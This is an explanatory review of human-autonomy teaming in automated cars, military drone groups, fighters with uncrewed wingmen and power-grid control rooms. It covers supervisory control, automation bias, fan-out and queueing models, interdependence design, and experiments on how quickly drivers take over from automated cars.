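# Human-Autonomy Teaming in Cars, Drone Swarms, Fighter Aircraft and Power Grids

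## What human-autonomy teaming is and how the four settings differ

Human-autonomy teaming is work in which people and partly self-directed machines depend on each other to reach a common goal. Examples include a fighter pilot sending a combat drone ahead to look for enemy aircraft, and an office worker telling a driverless taxi that it may go round a parked lorry. The subject is part of human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and draws on about four decades of research into automation. Its practical aim is to divide a job between person and machine so that the job still gets done when one of them fails. The right division differs between cars, drone swarms, fighter aircraft and power grids because the people in these settings have very different amounts of time, training and room for error.

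The machine in a human-autonomy team is an autonomous agent, which means it chooses some of its own actions within limits that people set. In their survey of the field, *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) rate human-autonomy teams high on both machine autonomy and human involvement. A system that runs by itself rates high on autonomy but low on involvement, so by their account it is not a team.

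Supervisory control is an older idea, dating from the 1970s, in which a person sets goals, watches the machine and steps in, but does not steer it moment by moment. Some machines work too fast for a person to supervise them this way. A relay on a high-voltage line can detect a short circuit and trigger the line's disconnection within a fraction of a second, before anyone in the control room has read the alarm. For such cases the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2021), a study by a US scientific advisory body for the Air Force Research Laboratory, uses the term "on-the-loop control". Nobody expects the person to catch an error before it happens, and they can only switch the automation off or change its behaviour for next time.

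### Tool or teammate

An autopilot holds an aircraft at the altitude the pilot sets. The pilot can check it against the altimeter, and trusts it with his life without much thought. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, compare this to choosing a floor in a lift. They expect the same pilot to recoil if told that an autonomous drone will replace his human wingman on a dangerous mission. His life depends on a machine's decisions in both cases. But the drone chooses its own manoeuvres, so he cannot verify them in advance, and his plan works only if the drone is where he needs it.

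Researchers differ on what separates autonomy from automation. The National Academies define an autonomous system by its ability to respond to situations that its designers did not program or anticipate. Lyons and colleagues say autonomy is "in the eye of the human beholder", since every machine runs on algorithms. For the person doing the work, predictability is probably the more useful test. A pilot can treat a machine as a tool if he can tell from the command exactly what it will do. Otherwise, he needs to know something about its goals and limits, much as he would with a colleague. By this test, the same uncrewed wingman might be a tool to an engineer who knows its software thoroughly and a teammate to the pilot.

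Human-autonomy teaming has little to do with whether the machine seems friendly. Lyons and colleagues contrast Paro, a robotic baby seal that draws strong social responses but has little or no autonomy, with a warehouse cart that picks its own goals and routes but has no apparent social relationship with the people around it. Some researchers object to calling any such arrangement a "team". The National Academies' committee found the word useful because it draws attention to how the partners coordinate, but added that the human should in general keep authority over the machine.

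### What happens to people who work with automation

Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For example, a grid operator has all three parts if she sees that a line is carrying 95% of its rated load, knows that the load shifted there when a parallel line failed, and expects a third line to overload if this one fails too. If she saw only the 95% reading, she would have only the first part.

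People who watch automation instead of doing the task tend to lose both this awareness and their skill, which is called the out-of-the-loop problem. According to the National Academies, they are slower to notice a problem and then slower to understand it. A driver who is watching a film when the car issues a take-over request (a signal that he must resume driving) has to work out, at motorway speed, which lane he is in and what is in front of him. Mica Endsley, who chaired the committee, has described an "automation conundrum" in which the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its overseer is to be ready when it fails.

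Vigilance loss is a narrower problem, in which people watching for a rare event get worse at spotting it the longer they watch. A drone operator who has stared at video of an empty road for three hours may miss the vehicle that finally appears, even though he knows what to do about it.

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's answer when other evidence contradicts it. For example, an advisory program misled by a faulty sensor might recommend switching off a power line, and the operator might approve even though a second display shows that the line is needed. The National Academies cite experiments in which wrong recommendations made people more likely to make the same error. This undermines the common safety argument that a person will independently catch the machine's mistakes. In an invented example, a machine errs once in 100 cases, and a person working alone would miss one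 in ten of those errors. If the two fail independently, an error gets through in one case in 1,000. If the machine's wrong answers sway the person half of the time, an error gets through in at least one case in 200. A human check therefore generally catches fewer errors than a calculation that assumes independence would predict.

Trust calibration means matching how much a person relies on a machine to how reliable it is in the situation at hand. A pilot might sensibly let an autonomous wingman choose its own route over open sea but not let it identify targets near an airliner's path. Pilots who trust the machine too much miss its errors, and those who trust it too little spend their attention checking work that was fine.

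Designers have two main ways of helping. The first is transparency, where the machine shows what it is doing, why, and what it expects to do next. Lyons and colleagues describe an experiment in which a path planner proposed new routes for a drone. When the display showed the reason for a change, people accepted the proposals twice as often, which is an improvement only if the proposals were right. An earlier correlation between how much people trusted the planner and how often they complied also disappeared, perhaps because people were now judging the reasons instead of relying on a general feeling about the machine.

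The second is adjustable autonomy, where the division of work can change during operation. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a working system in Ukraine's army. An operator marks an area on a map, and software calculates collision-free routes for a group of cargo drones. The drones take off one after another and fly there without satellite navigation. The operator switches between them with one click and flies each by hand only in the last minutes of the mission. In this system the operator decides when to change the division of work, but in other designs the machine changes it, for instance when it detects that its operator is overloaded.

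### The person's job in each setting

**Cars.** SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels:

- Level 0: the driver does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking.
- Level 1: the car handles either steering or speed.
- Level 2: the car handles both, and the driver watches the road throughout.
- Level 3: the car drives itself in limited conditions, and the driver may look away but must respond to a take-over request.
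- Level 4: the car drives itself in limited conditions and needs no driver as a fallback.
- Level 5: the car drives itself wherever a person could.

The human's job changes abruptly between levels on this scale. At Level 2 the driver must supervise constantly. At Level 3 the driver only has to be ready to take over. At Level 4 there may be nobody at the wheel, and the human role becomes remote assistance. A person elsewhere advises the vehicle without steering it, for example on whether a row of traffic cones closes the lane.

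Level 2 systems are common in private cars. The largest Level 4 service in the United States is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet. It reached 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and had roughly 4,000 cars in October (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). It provided about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, according to state data cited by Hubbard (2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

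**Drone swarms.** The operator assigns areas, targets or routes, watches several machines at once and decides which of them needs attention. People use the word "swarm" loosely. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), a commentary on a Ukrainian military news site, complains that large Russian attacks with Shahed drones are routinely called swarms. Many drones can be in the air at once without coordinating with each other or sharing an operator, and the teaming problem comes from the shared operator.

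Small groups of drones, each under one person, were in combat use by late 2026. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, reported that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, assigns five bomber drones to a single operator because it is short of people. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine credits its multi-drone system with doubling one battalion's cargo deliveries within a month. The ministry is working to spread the technology, and it gave no count of drones lost and no comparison with a unit that lacked the system.

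**Fighter aircraft.** A pilot with uncrewed wingmen flies her own aircraft in combat and also gives tasks to the drones flying with her. She has to supervise them with whatever attention she has left from flying and fighting.

The US versions, called collaborative combat aircraft, were still in testing at the end of 2026. The Air Force ordered production aircraft from General Atomics and Anduril in June and wants more than 150 by the end of the decade (DefenseScoop, *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics*, 2026). It separately bought the software that directs them, so that it can update one without the other (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*). A pilot may therefore find that a familiar airframe behaves differently after an update. Both companies' drones have fired a missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert.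 General Atomics' aircraft was flying alongside crewed fighters by September, but Trevithick (2026), in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*, said actual teaming trials were still to come.

**Power grids.** A transmission system operator runs a high-voltage grid from a control room. The staff on shift monitor power flows and voltages, switch lines in and out of service, tell power stations to raise or lower their output, and phone neighbouring operators when a problem crosses a border. Much of the underlying work has been automatic for decades. Control software adjusts power stations every few seconds, and relays isolate faults. AI programs that recommend actions to the staff are newer and mostly in trials.

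The table compares the four settings. Time budget means the time between the first sign that a person is needed and the last moment when acting still helps. The entries are order-of-magnitude estimates, and those for wingmen are based on plans and tests.

| | Automated cars | Drone swarms | Fighters with uncrewed wingmen | Power grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time budget | Seconds for a driver; often minutes for a remote assistant once the car has stopped | Seconds to minutes | Seconds in close combat, minutes at long range | Usually minutes; automatic devices cover the first seconds |
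| Machines per person | One per driver; many per remote assistant | A handful in current combat use | A few, in plans | A whole network, shared by a small shift |
| Training | Ordinary licence; company training for remote assistants | Weeks to months | Years | Months to years, with simulator drills |
| Who is harmed by failure | Passengers and other road users | Troops who rely on the drones; civilians nearby | The pilot, friendly forces, people below | Up to millions of customers |
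| Minimal risk condition | Usually: a stopped car | Partly: hover, land or return | Partly: orbit or return | None for the grid as a whole |
| Adversary | Rarely | Yes: jamming and gunfire | Yes | Sometimes: cyberattack and sabotage |
| How often things go wrong | Rarely per driver, often enough across a fleet to count | Routinely | Too few flights to tell | Small disturbances daily, large blackouts years apart |

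Of the operators in the four settings, drivers of private cars have the least training, yet they have only seconds to respond. Fighter pilots also have only seconds, but air forces select them and train them for years. The number of machines one person can supervise before performance falls, known as fan-out, depends largely on how often each machine needs help and for how long. A remote assistant can therefore supervise far more cars than a pilot can supervise autonomous wingmen.

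The differences in the bottom row limit what anyone can learn about each setting. Car fleets have enough crashes for statistical analysis. Large blackouts are so rare that investigators study them one at a time, and wingmen have no combat record. Experiments fill some of the gap, but Chen and colleagues note that most of the 76 human-autonomy teaming studies in an earlier review were done in the laboratory and had limited bearing on real work.

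### Stopping, flying on and keeping the balance

A minimal risk condition is a stable state that a machine can reach on its own when it cannot go on. For a car, the obvious one is a standstill, which it can reach by braking and which its wheels and brakes maintain without further decisions. A remote assistant can be useful only because stopping gives them time to respond. But stopping can create a new danger if the car halts in a tunnel, on a railway crossing or in front of an ambulance.

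An aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air. A wingman that loses contact with its pilot can circle or fly home along a preplanned route, but either option burns fuel, and it needs a runway or recovery equipment to land. Small drones with rotors can hover or land almost anywhere, but their batteries limit how long they can hover, and a drone that lands among enemy troops is effectively lost. An opponent can also exploit any fixed fallback. If drones always turn for home when the radio link fails, for example, jamming the link is enough to end the attack.

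A grid cannot pause at all. It stores very little energy in its wires, so generation has to match consumption from moment to moment. Any gap between them first comes out of, or goes into, the motion of the heavy rotors in power stations, which all turn in step with the grid's frequency (50 cycles a second, or 50 Hz, in Europe). If consumption exceeds generation, the rotors slow down. To a first approximation the frequency changes at the rate

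$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{f_0}{2H}\,\Delta P$$

where $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $\Delta P$ is generation minus consumption as a fraction of the capacity of the running generators, and $H$ is the number of seconds for which the energy in the rotors could supply that full capacity. Suppose $H$ is 5 seconds and a power station fails, leaving a shortfall of 2%. The frequency then falls by 0.1 Hz every second. With no response from other plants it would reach 49 Hz in ten seconds, and at about that point European grids start cutting off customers automatically to save the rest.

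Operators could not diagnose the fault and telephone a power station within ten seconds, so reserve plants and batteries respond to the falling frequency automatically. This gives operators minutes to find replacement power and rearrange the flows. If the automatic response falls short, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which widens the gap between supply and demand and slows the remaining rotors further. This continues until the grid blacks out, and operators then have to restart it piece by piece, matching supply to demand at every step.

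## What theory predicts about time, numbers and interdependence

It takes models of attention, memory and waiting to explain why the same automation might work in one setting and fail in another. Most of these models come from process plants, robotics laboratories and air traffic control, but they apply to almost any job that a person shares with a machine.

### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a process plant can make its operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who often has to notice that the automation has failed, work out why, and take over. Automation also removes the daily practice that made operators good at this. Because they take over only when something has gone wrong, they need more skill than they did when they ran the plant by hand.

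Manual skills, especially timing, fade with disuse. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting, while one who is out of practice overshoots and then corrects too hard. The out-of-practice operator cannot easily tell whether the swings on the display come from the fault or from these corrections. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. A driver who looks up from a film has a few seconds to do this, whereas manual plant operators, according to Bainbridge, might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

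Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. On a grid, for example, devices that hold the voltage steady can use up their range of adjustment while operators still see a normal reading, until shortly before the voltage collapses. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously.

Her remedies depend on how fast a process fails and how cheaply it can stop. If stopping is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If the process can wait several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and step in. If it fails within seconds and without warning, it needs an automatic response. Where that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the system. When failures are a little slower, people can gain time with thoroughly drilled responses, which require frequent practice on a realistic simulator.

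Fighter pilots drill such responses, grids leave the first seconds to relays and reserve plants, and a driverless taxi can usually stop. The driver of a Level 3 car, by contrast, has only seconds to act and usually no simulator training, although the car could often come to a controlled stop by itself. Bainbridge's reasoning therefore favours a car that stops safely when its driver does not respond over one that depends on the driver to take over.

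Aviation has become safer since 1983 as people have learned to work around these problems, but the problems remain. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, by Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, cites reviews from 2012 and 2018 that both found many of the ironies unresolved.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. Remote assistance for robotaxis may be an exception. If a private car improves so that it needs its driver once a year instead of once a week, the driver loses nearly all their practice. If robotaxis improve by the same factor, the company can assign more cars to each assistant, who then still handles as many requests per hour, though the requests will probably be more unusual.

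### Which part of the job the machine does

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides tasks into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The table applies the stages to an invented task in each setting.

| Task | Gathering information | Analysing it | Choosing an action | Carrying it out |
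|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi meets traffic cones | Car's sensors detect the cones | Car cannot tell whether the lane is closed, and asks | Remote assistant confirms the closure; car picks a path | Car steers round |
| Drones search for a lorry | Drones film the area | Software marks likely vehicles | Operator picks which to inspect | Drones fly there |
| Wingman scouts an enemy radar | Wingman's receivers pick up the signal | Software estimates the radar's type and position | Pilot decides how close to send the drone | Wingman flies the route |
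| Grid operator relieves an overloaded line | Meters report the flow on each line | Software simulates further failures | Operator chooses from a list of remedies | Power stations change their output |

In all four examples a person makes or shapes the choice, but usually relies on the machine's analysis. If the drones' software fails to mark a camouflaged lorry, the operator will probably never consider it. Keeping a human at the decision stage therefore protects better against bad choices than against bad analysis.

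A single "level of automation" hides these differences, and researchers disagree about how useful such levels are. In the debate that Nylin and colleagues review, the human factors researcher David Kaber argued that engineers eventually have to specify who does what in which situation, and that levels are a convenient way to do so. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that levels are a poor predictor of workload in complex jobs. These positions are compatible if levels are used to describe a design and not to predict how well people will work with it.

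### How many machines one person can supervise

Fan-out depends on two times. Neglect time ($NT$) is how long a machine works acceptably without human attention. Interaction time ($IT$) is how long a person then needs to bring it back up to standard. Each machine therefore takes up a fraction $IT/(NT+IT)$ of the person's time, which Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the robot's attention demand. Fan-out is the number of such fractions that fit into one person's whole attention:

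$$FO = \frac{NT+IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

Suppose a drone can fly for three minutes unattended and then needs one minute of help. While it flies alone, the operator can help three others, so she can manage four in total.

Both times depend on more than the machine itself. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot's neglect time shrinks as obstacles get denser, and that users who distrust a robot step in sooner. Slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time without necessarily making it more useful. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) show in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* that neglect time also depends on the standard of performance. A drone has a longer neglect time and a higher fan-out if its commander only cares that it arrives eventually than if he will not tolerate it straying from its route.

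The formula also assumes that a person attends to each machine the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time ($WT$):

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT+WT} + 1$$

A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs attention. With an average wait of one minute, the fan-out in the four-drone example falls to 2.5. Cummings and Mitchell applied their formula to a simulation in which operators supervised four drones attacking air defences. Including the waits reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and most of the waiting came from lost situation awareness. The reduction was still 36% with management by exception, where the software acts unless the operator objects. More automation shortens the wait for a busy operator but does not ensure that the operator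 notices a problem promptly.

The fan-out formula needs a further correction for a fighter pilot, because she also has an aircraft to fly. If she can spare a fraction $a$ of her attention, her fan-out is at most $a(NT/IT+1)$. Suppose a drone wingman flies for 110 seconds between commands and needs 10 seconds of attention for each. Someone on the ground with nothing else to do could in principle manage 12. A pilot with 20% of her attention to spare could manage two, and if a dogfight cut that to 5%, she could not manage even one. Planners should therefore count only the drones that a pilot can supervise in the busiest minutes of a mission, or assume that the drones will need nothing from her then.

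### When many machines need help at once

Average times can conceal trouble even when the average looks comfortable. In an illustrative case, one remote assistant has 43 cars, and each request takes 30 seconds. If each car sends a request every 40 minutes, its neglect time is 39.5 minutes and the fan-out is 80. The assistant is busy for

$$\frac{43 \times 0.5}{40} \approx 54\%$$

of the time. This is below the 70% above which, according to studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite, operators perform significantly worse. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, the simplest queueing formula gives an average wait of about 35 seconds. Waits grow steeply as a service nears full capacity, a standard result that *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) applies to doctors. At 90% busy, the same formula gives four and a half minutes.

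Now suppose that a power cut turns off traffic lights across the city, as happened in San Francisco in December 2025, and each car needs help every 5 minutes. The fan-out falls to 10 and the work needs 4.3 assistants. More than eight requests come in each minute, but the one assistant can clear only two. The queue grows until so many cars are waiting that the rest send only two requests a minute. By then about nine cars are driving, one is being helped and 33 are stopped in the queue, each for about 16 minutes. In practice the delays could be worse, because stopped cars block other cars, which then need help too.

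The requests were no longer independent. Crandall and colleagues explicitly assume that robots are independent, by which they mean that no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's. The staffing calculation also requires requests to be independent in time, so that one car's trouble does not make another's more likely. This condition is easy to overlook because it holds on most days.

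Large pools of assistants save staff only while cars need help independently of one another. A common rule in queueing theory is to staff for the average load plus a margin proportional to its square root. A hundred fleets like the one above would have 4,300 cars and create work for about 54 assistants on an ordinary day. With a margin of twice the square root, a shared centre would need 69 people instead of 100. But the power cut would create work for 430, leaving the shared centre 361 people short, compared with 330 if it had kept all 100.

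Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024), in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, used traffic data to model automated cars joining motorways at 1,097 points in three Californian counties. They found that remote supervision would need over 99% fewer people than putting a supervisor in every car. That is plausible for merging, which each car does at its own time, but it is little help in estimating how many supervisors a city-wide failure would require. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) considers an emergency in which many automated cars need a remote driver at once. There would be 147,000 requests but only 19,072 remote drivers, the number a standard call-centre formula gives for supporting all US driving.

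Better models let requests arrive in batches. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) analyse a system in which software simulates several situations a car may soon meet and sends them to many remote workers at once. They still found remote support substantially more efficient than a safety driver in each car. Each batch in their system comes from a single car, but similar mathematics could describe many cars reacting to one event.

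Somebody also has to notice that the requests have a common cause. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) separates a fleet manager, who watches for abnormal patterns, from remote operators, who each help one vehicle at a time. It cites an argument that one person cannot do both jobs because each requires its own situation awareness. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote operators guiding cars through road works, suggests that people can handle a few requests in parallel. Its participants were more satisfied handling two requests than one, but they were alert and fresh.

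Shared causes are more common in the other settings. Jamming can hit every drone in a swarm at once. When enemy fighters appear, all the wingmen may need instructions just when the pilot has the least attention to spare. Failures on a grid are physically linked, because when one line fails, its power immediately flows through the others. Fan-out is therefore of little use for grids, where operators manage one connected system rather than many separate machines.

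### What each partner needs from the other

Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, compare playing a piece of music alone with playing it as a duet. The notes are the same, but in a duet each player also has to coordinate with the other. Johnson and Vera use "interdependence" for the relationships through which partners manage such needs, and they distinguish required relationships from opportunistic ones. The relationship is required when an autonomous wingman may not fire without the pilot's permission. If the wingman also warns her of a missile that her own sensors missed, the warning is opportunistic, because the mission could go ahead without it but would be more dangerous.

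Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues built a design method around this idea, called interdependence analysis. Designers break the work into small steps. For each step they ask who can do it, who could help, and what the two would need from each other. They sort these needs under three headings:

- Observability: each partner can see the relevant parts of the other's state and of the situation.
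- Predictability: each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to rely on them.
- Directability: each can influence what the other does.

When a drone wingman scouts a radar, for instance, the pilot needs to see its fuel level and whether the radar is tracking it, know roughly when it will arrive, and have a way to call it back. If the radio link fails, she loses both observability and directability, but she can still predict where the drone will be if it follows a fallback route she already knows.

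The same questions expose a weakness in a bare take-over request. The driver hears an alarm and knows he must steer, but he has to find out why himself. A display that showed the blocked lane before the alarm would give him some observability while he still had time to use it.

Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, add that these dependencies shift as time runs short. A person who formally approves every strike has little control if each approval must come within two seconds. They recommend preparing "plays", predefined patterns of joint action like those of a sports team, so that the partners do not have to negotiate under pressure. They based their recommendations on a literature review and two expert workshops and did not test them on working teams.

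### Fixed roles or closer cooperation

Designers can settle the division of work before a mission or let the partners adjust it as they go. *Orchestrating Humans and Non-Human Teammates to Counter Security Threats* (Stensrud, Mikkelsen and Valaker, 2023) compares three approaches. With fixed levels of automation, designers assign each task in advance. With mixed initiative, either partner can take on a task when it is better placed to do it. In coactive design, which includes interdependence analysis, the partners continually share their status and intentions and adapt to each other.

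Stensrud and colleagues argue that fixed levels suit environments with few elements and slow change, because designers can foresee the tasks and the partners need little communication. When many elements interact and change quickly, designers can't list the tasks in advance, and continuous feedback becomes worth the effort.

They applied the argument to an imagined mission in which F-35 pilots and wingmen attack air defences, drawing on workshops with military officers. Their ratings only partly support it. Against complex defences, they rated coordination "high" with fixed levels, though these required a lot of planning, and only "medium" with coactive design. The rating for fixed levels fell to "medium" when the air threat changed quickly. If these judgements are right, fast change is a bigger problem for fixed roles than complexity is. They also warn that coactive design may, at least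 initially, be too reactive for time-critical tasks, including many in air combat.

Relays on a power grid can have completely fixed roles, even though they act faster than any person in the four settings, because the right response to a short circuit is nearly always to disconnect the line. Whether fixed roles work probably depends on whether designers can specify the right response in advance. Fast change makes this harder when it brings new situations, but not when a familiar event happens quickly.

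In a later article, *Exploring human-autonomy teaming methods in challenging environments* (2024), Stensrud and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, because one part of a mission may be stable while another changes. A wingman might follow fixed rules for avoiding collisions but decide with the pilot how to approach a target.

### Asking at the right level and in time

A machine that needs help has to ask in terms the person can use, and early enough for the answer to matter. Lundberg and Johansson (2020), in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators and ... control systems*, present a method for analysing both, called the Joint Control Framework. It has six levels of control, here with examples from a power grid:

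- Frames: what kind of situation this is, such as a storm or a cyberattack.
- Effects: the overall goals, such as keeping every city supplied.
- Values: trade-offs between goals, such as cost against safety margin.
- Generic plans: standard approaches, such as moving power to another route.
- Implementations: a particular version of the plan, such as lowering the output of one named power station.
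- Physical: the state of individual objects, such as the load on one line.

An analyst draws these levels as six parallel lines, with time running from left to right, and marks each point where someone perceives, decides or acts. The chart shows where a person has to make a decision at one level using information from another.

Lundberg and Johansson give the example of a design for managing drone traffic over a city. The operator sees congestion as a heat map and can set a limit on it directly, so the information, the decision and the action are all at the level of values. If the screen showed only individual drones, the operator would have to infer the congestion from their positions and then guess which flights to cancel. Automation can create the opposite problem, because an operator who doubts the heat map needs a way to trace it back to the individual flights.

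The score also shows when an answer stops being useful. Nylin and colleagues modelled an air traffic controller working with an imagined, highly autonomous system. Two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other, and the best solution is to turn one right. But this would take it near a neighbouring controller's airspace, so the system consults the human. The human has to reply before the aircraft reaches its turning point, well before the two would meet.

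A car has the same kind of early deadline. Suppose it is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a barrier 240 metres away, which it would reach in 8 seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, it needs

$$\frac{30^2}{2 \times 4} = 112.5 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. The driver must start braking within the first 127.5 metres, so the time budget is 4.25 seconds and not 8. In that time he has to notice the alarm, find the barrier, decide what to do and move his foot.

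Lundberg and Johansson do not think designers can always supply the right information at the right time, because that would require anticipating every situation. Their framework describes how people and machines interact but does not predict how well a person will perform. When they published it, nobody had used it throughout a complete design project. Nylin and colleagues tried it on a single scripted scenario.

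### Predictions for the four settings

Bainbridge's ironies of automation imply that a driver who has looked away should be able to grip the wheel within a few seconds but will drive worse than usual for some time afterwards. If experiments showed that driving quality recovered as fast as the grip, this would count against Bainbridge's account. For remote assistants, the queueing models predict short waits on most days and long waits clustered around disturbances that affect many vehicles at once.

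Theory predicts that drone operators can manage fewer drones than the simple fan-out formula gives, mainly because they notice problems late. Commands that address a whole group should raise the number, since one interaction serves several drones. The benefit should shrink when jamming or losses force the operator to deal with the drones one by one.

Theory predicts that pilots will cope with drone wingmen during transit but struggle when the fighting starts, neglecting either the drones or their own aircraft. Short, prepared commands should work better then than anything that requires discussion, even if closer cooperation is better while planning the attack.

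In grid control rooms, AI advice should help most with familiar overloads that leave operators several minutes to act. When several faults occur together, operators would have to check the advice while working out the state of the grid again, so it might save them little or no time. Problems should also be more common at the borders between areas run by different control rooms, where operators see less of what their counterparts are doing.

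The models leave out a good deal. Fan-out measures how long an answer takes, not whether it is right, so someone who approves everything instantly would appear to have high capacity. It also treats idle time as spare capacity, although Cummings and Mitchell note that boredom, like overload, can reduce situation awareness. None of the models covers in much detail how several people on a shift divide their work, or how fear of blame affects a decision to overrule the machine. The queueing models treat disturbances as random, but an enemy will try to cause them when the operator is busiest.

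## Experiments on drivers taking over from automated cars

Experiments on automated cars mostly measure how quickly a driver who has looked away can resume driving, and how well they then drive. Bainbridge's account predicts that drivers will put their hands back on the wheel before they regain their understanding of the traffic. The experiments broadly support this, but most lasted minutes and took place in simulators.

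### The standard experiment

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a typical set-up, used at Delft University of Technology. Participants sat in a simulator while the simulated car drove itself along a motorway at 100 km/h. To keep their minds off the road, they did a memory task, saying whether each item in a series matched one from a few places earlier. Between 30 and 60 seconds into the drive, the car approached a collision blocking its lane. Seven seconds before the car would have reached it, three beeps sounded and "Please Take Over!" appeared on the windscreen. Each participant went through this nine times. According to *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), which appears to use the same experiment, participants had to take control immediately, change lanes to pass the collision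 and hand control back to the car.

Most researchers call the seven seconds the time budget. "Lead time" is a better name, because the true time budget is shorter, as in the earlier example of the barrier.

Take-over time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers commonly count an input once the steering wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10%. They have no such convention for measuring how well the driver then drives. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found 38 different indicators of how a take-over went, from sideways acceleration to heart rate. Some of these can mislead. For example, a driver who brakes violently scores well on distance from the obstacle.

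### One take-over, second by second

At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres per second, so with a seven-second lead time the obstacle is 194 metres away. The intermediate times in the timeline below are invented, but the driver's first input comes at 2.7 seconds, close to the average across published experiments.

| Time since request | What the driver does | Distance left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Hears the beeps | 194 m |
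| 0.7 s | Looks up from his phone | 175 m |
| 1.5 s | Puts the phone down and reaches for the wheel | 153 m |
| 2.2 s | Has his hands on the wheel and a foot over the brake | 133 m |
| 2.7 s | Starts to brake | 119 m |

The car needs 96 metres to stop when braking at 4 metres per second squared, so the driver has to start braking within 3.5 seconds. This driver does so with 0.8 seconds to spare. A driver who needed 5 seconds would have 56 metres left and would have to brake at about 7 metres per second squared, which is close to an emergency stop. He could also swerve, but he would have little time to check whether the next lane was free.

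### How long drivers take

The largest meta-analysis, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), covers 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The mean take-over time was 2.72 seconds, but group means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The table gives the average differences between conditions compared within the same experiment.

| Comparison | Change in mean take-over time |
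|---|---|
| Longer lead time instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no task* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road* | +0.49 s |
| Watching or reading something hands-free, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Any request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second take-over instead of the first | −1.00 s |
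| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request* | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer experiments.

Drivers took over more slowly when they were given more time. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and took about 20 seconds. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they want to. When people have time, they check their mirrors and adjust their seat before they take the wheel. The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds therefore depends partly on the lead times researchers chose and is not a fixed human limit.

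For the same reason, a fast take-over can be a bad sign. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. In a 2013 experiment tabulated by Liang and colleagues, drivers took over in 2.1 seconds with a five-second lead time and in 2.9 seconds with a seven-second one. The researchers recommended a lead time of at least seven seconds, although situation awareness was still low.

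Seven seconds has since become a common lead time in experiments. Liang and colleagues doubt that it is enough for many drivers, and recommendations from the studies in their table range from 5 to 15 seconds. They also subtracted take-over times from the recommended lead times. On average, drivers made their first input after 2.65 seconds, which left another 6 seconds of the recommended time. These recommendations therefore imply that drivers need most of the lead time after they have started to steer or brake.

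Average takeover times also don't show how slow the slowest drivers are, and those drivers matter most for safety. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) analysed takeovers by 87 people in simulators at University College London and Loughborough University. The car drove itself for two to four minutes while they played Tetris on a handheld phone, watched a film on a mounted phone, read a magazine, did a puzzle, drank water, pretended to eat popcorn or did nothing. They then had up to 30 seconds to take over and were told to do so when they felt "ready and safe". Mean times ranged from 3.1 seconds for doing nothing to 5.3 seconds for Tetris, but individual times ranged from 0.7 to 24.4 seconds.

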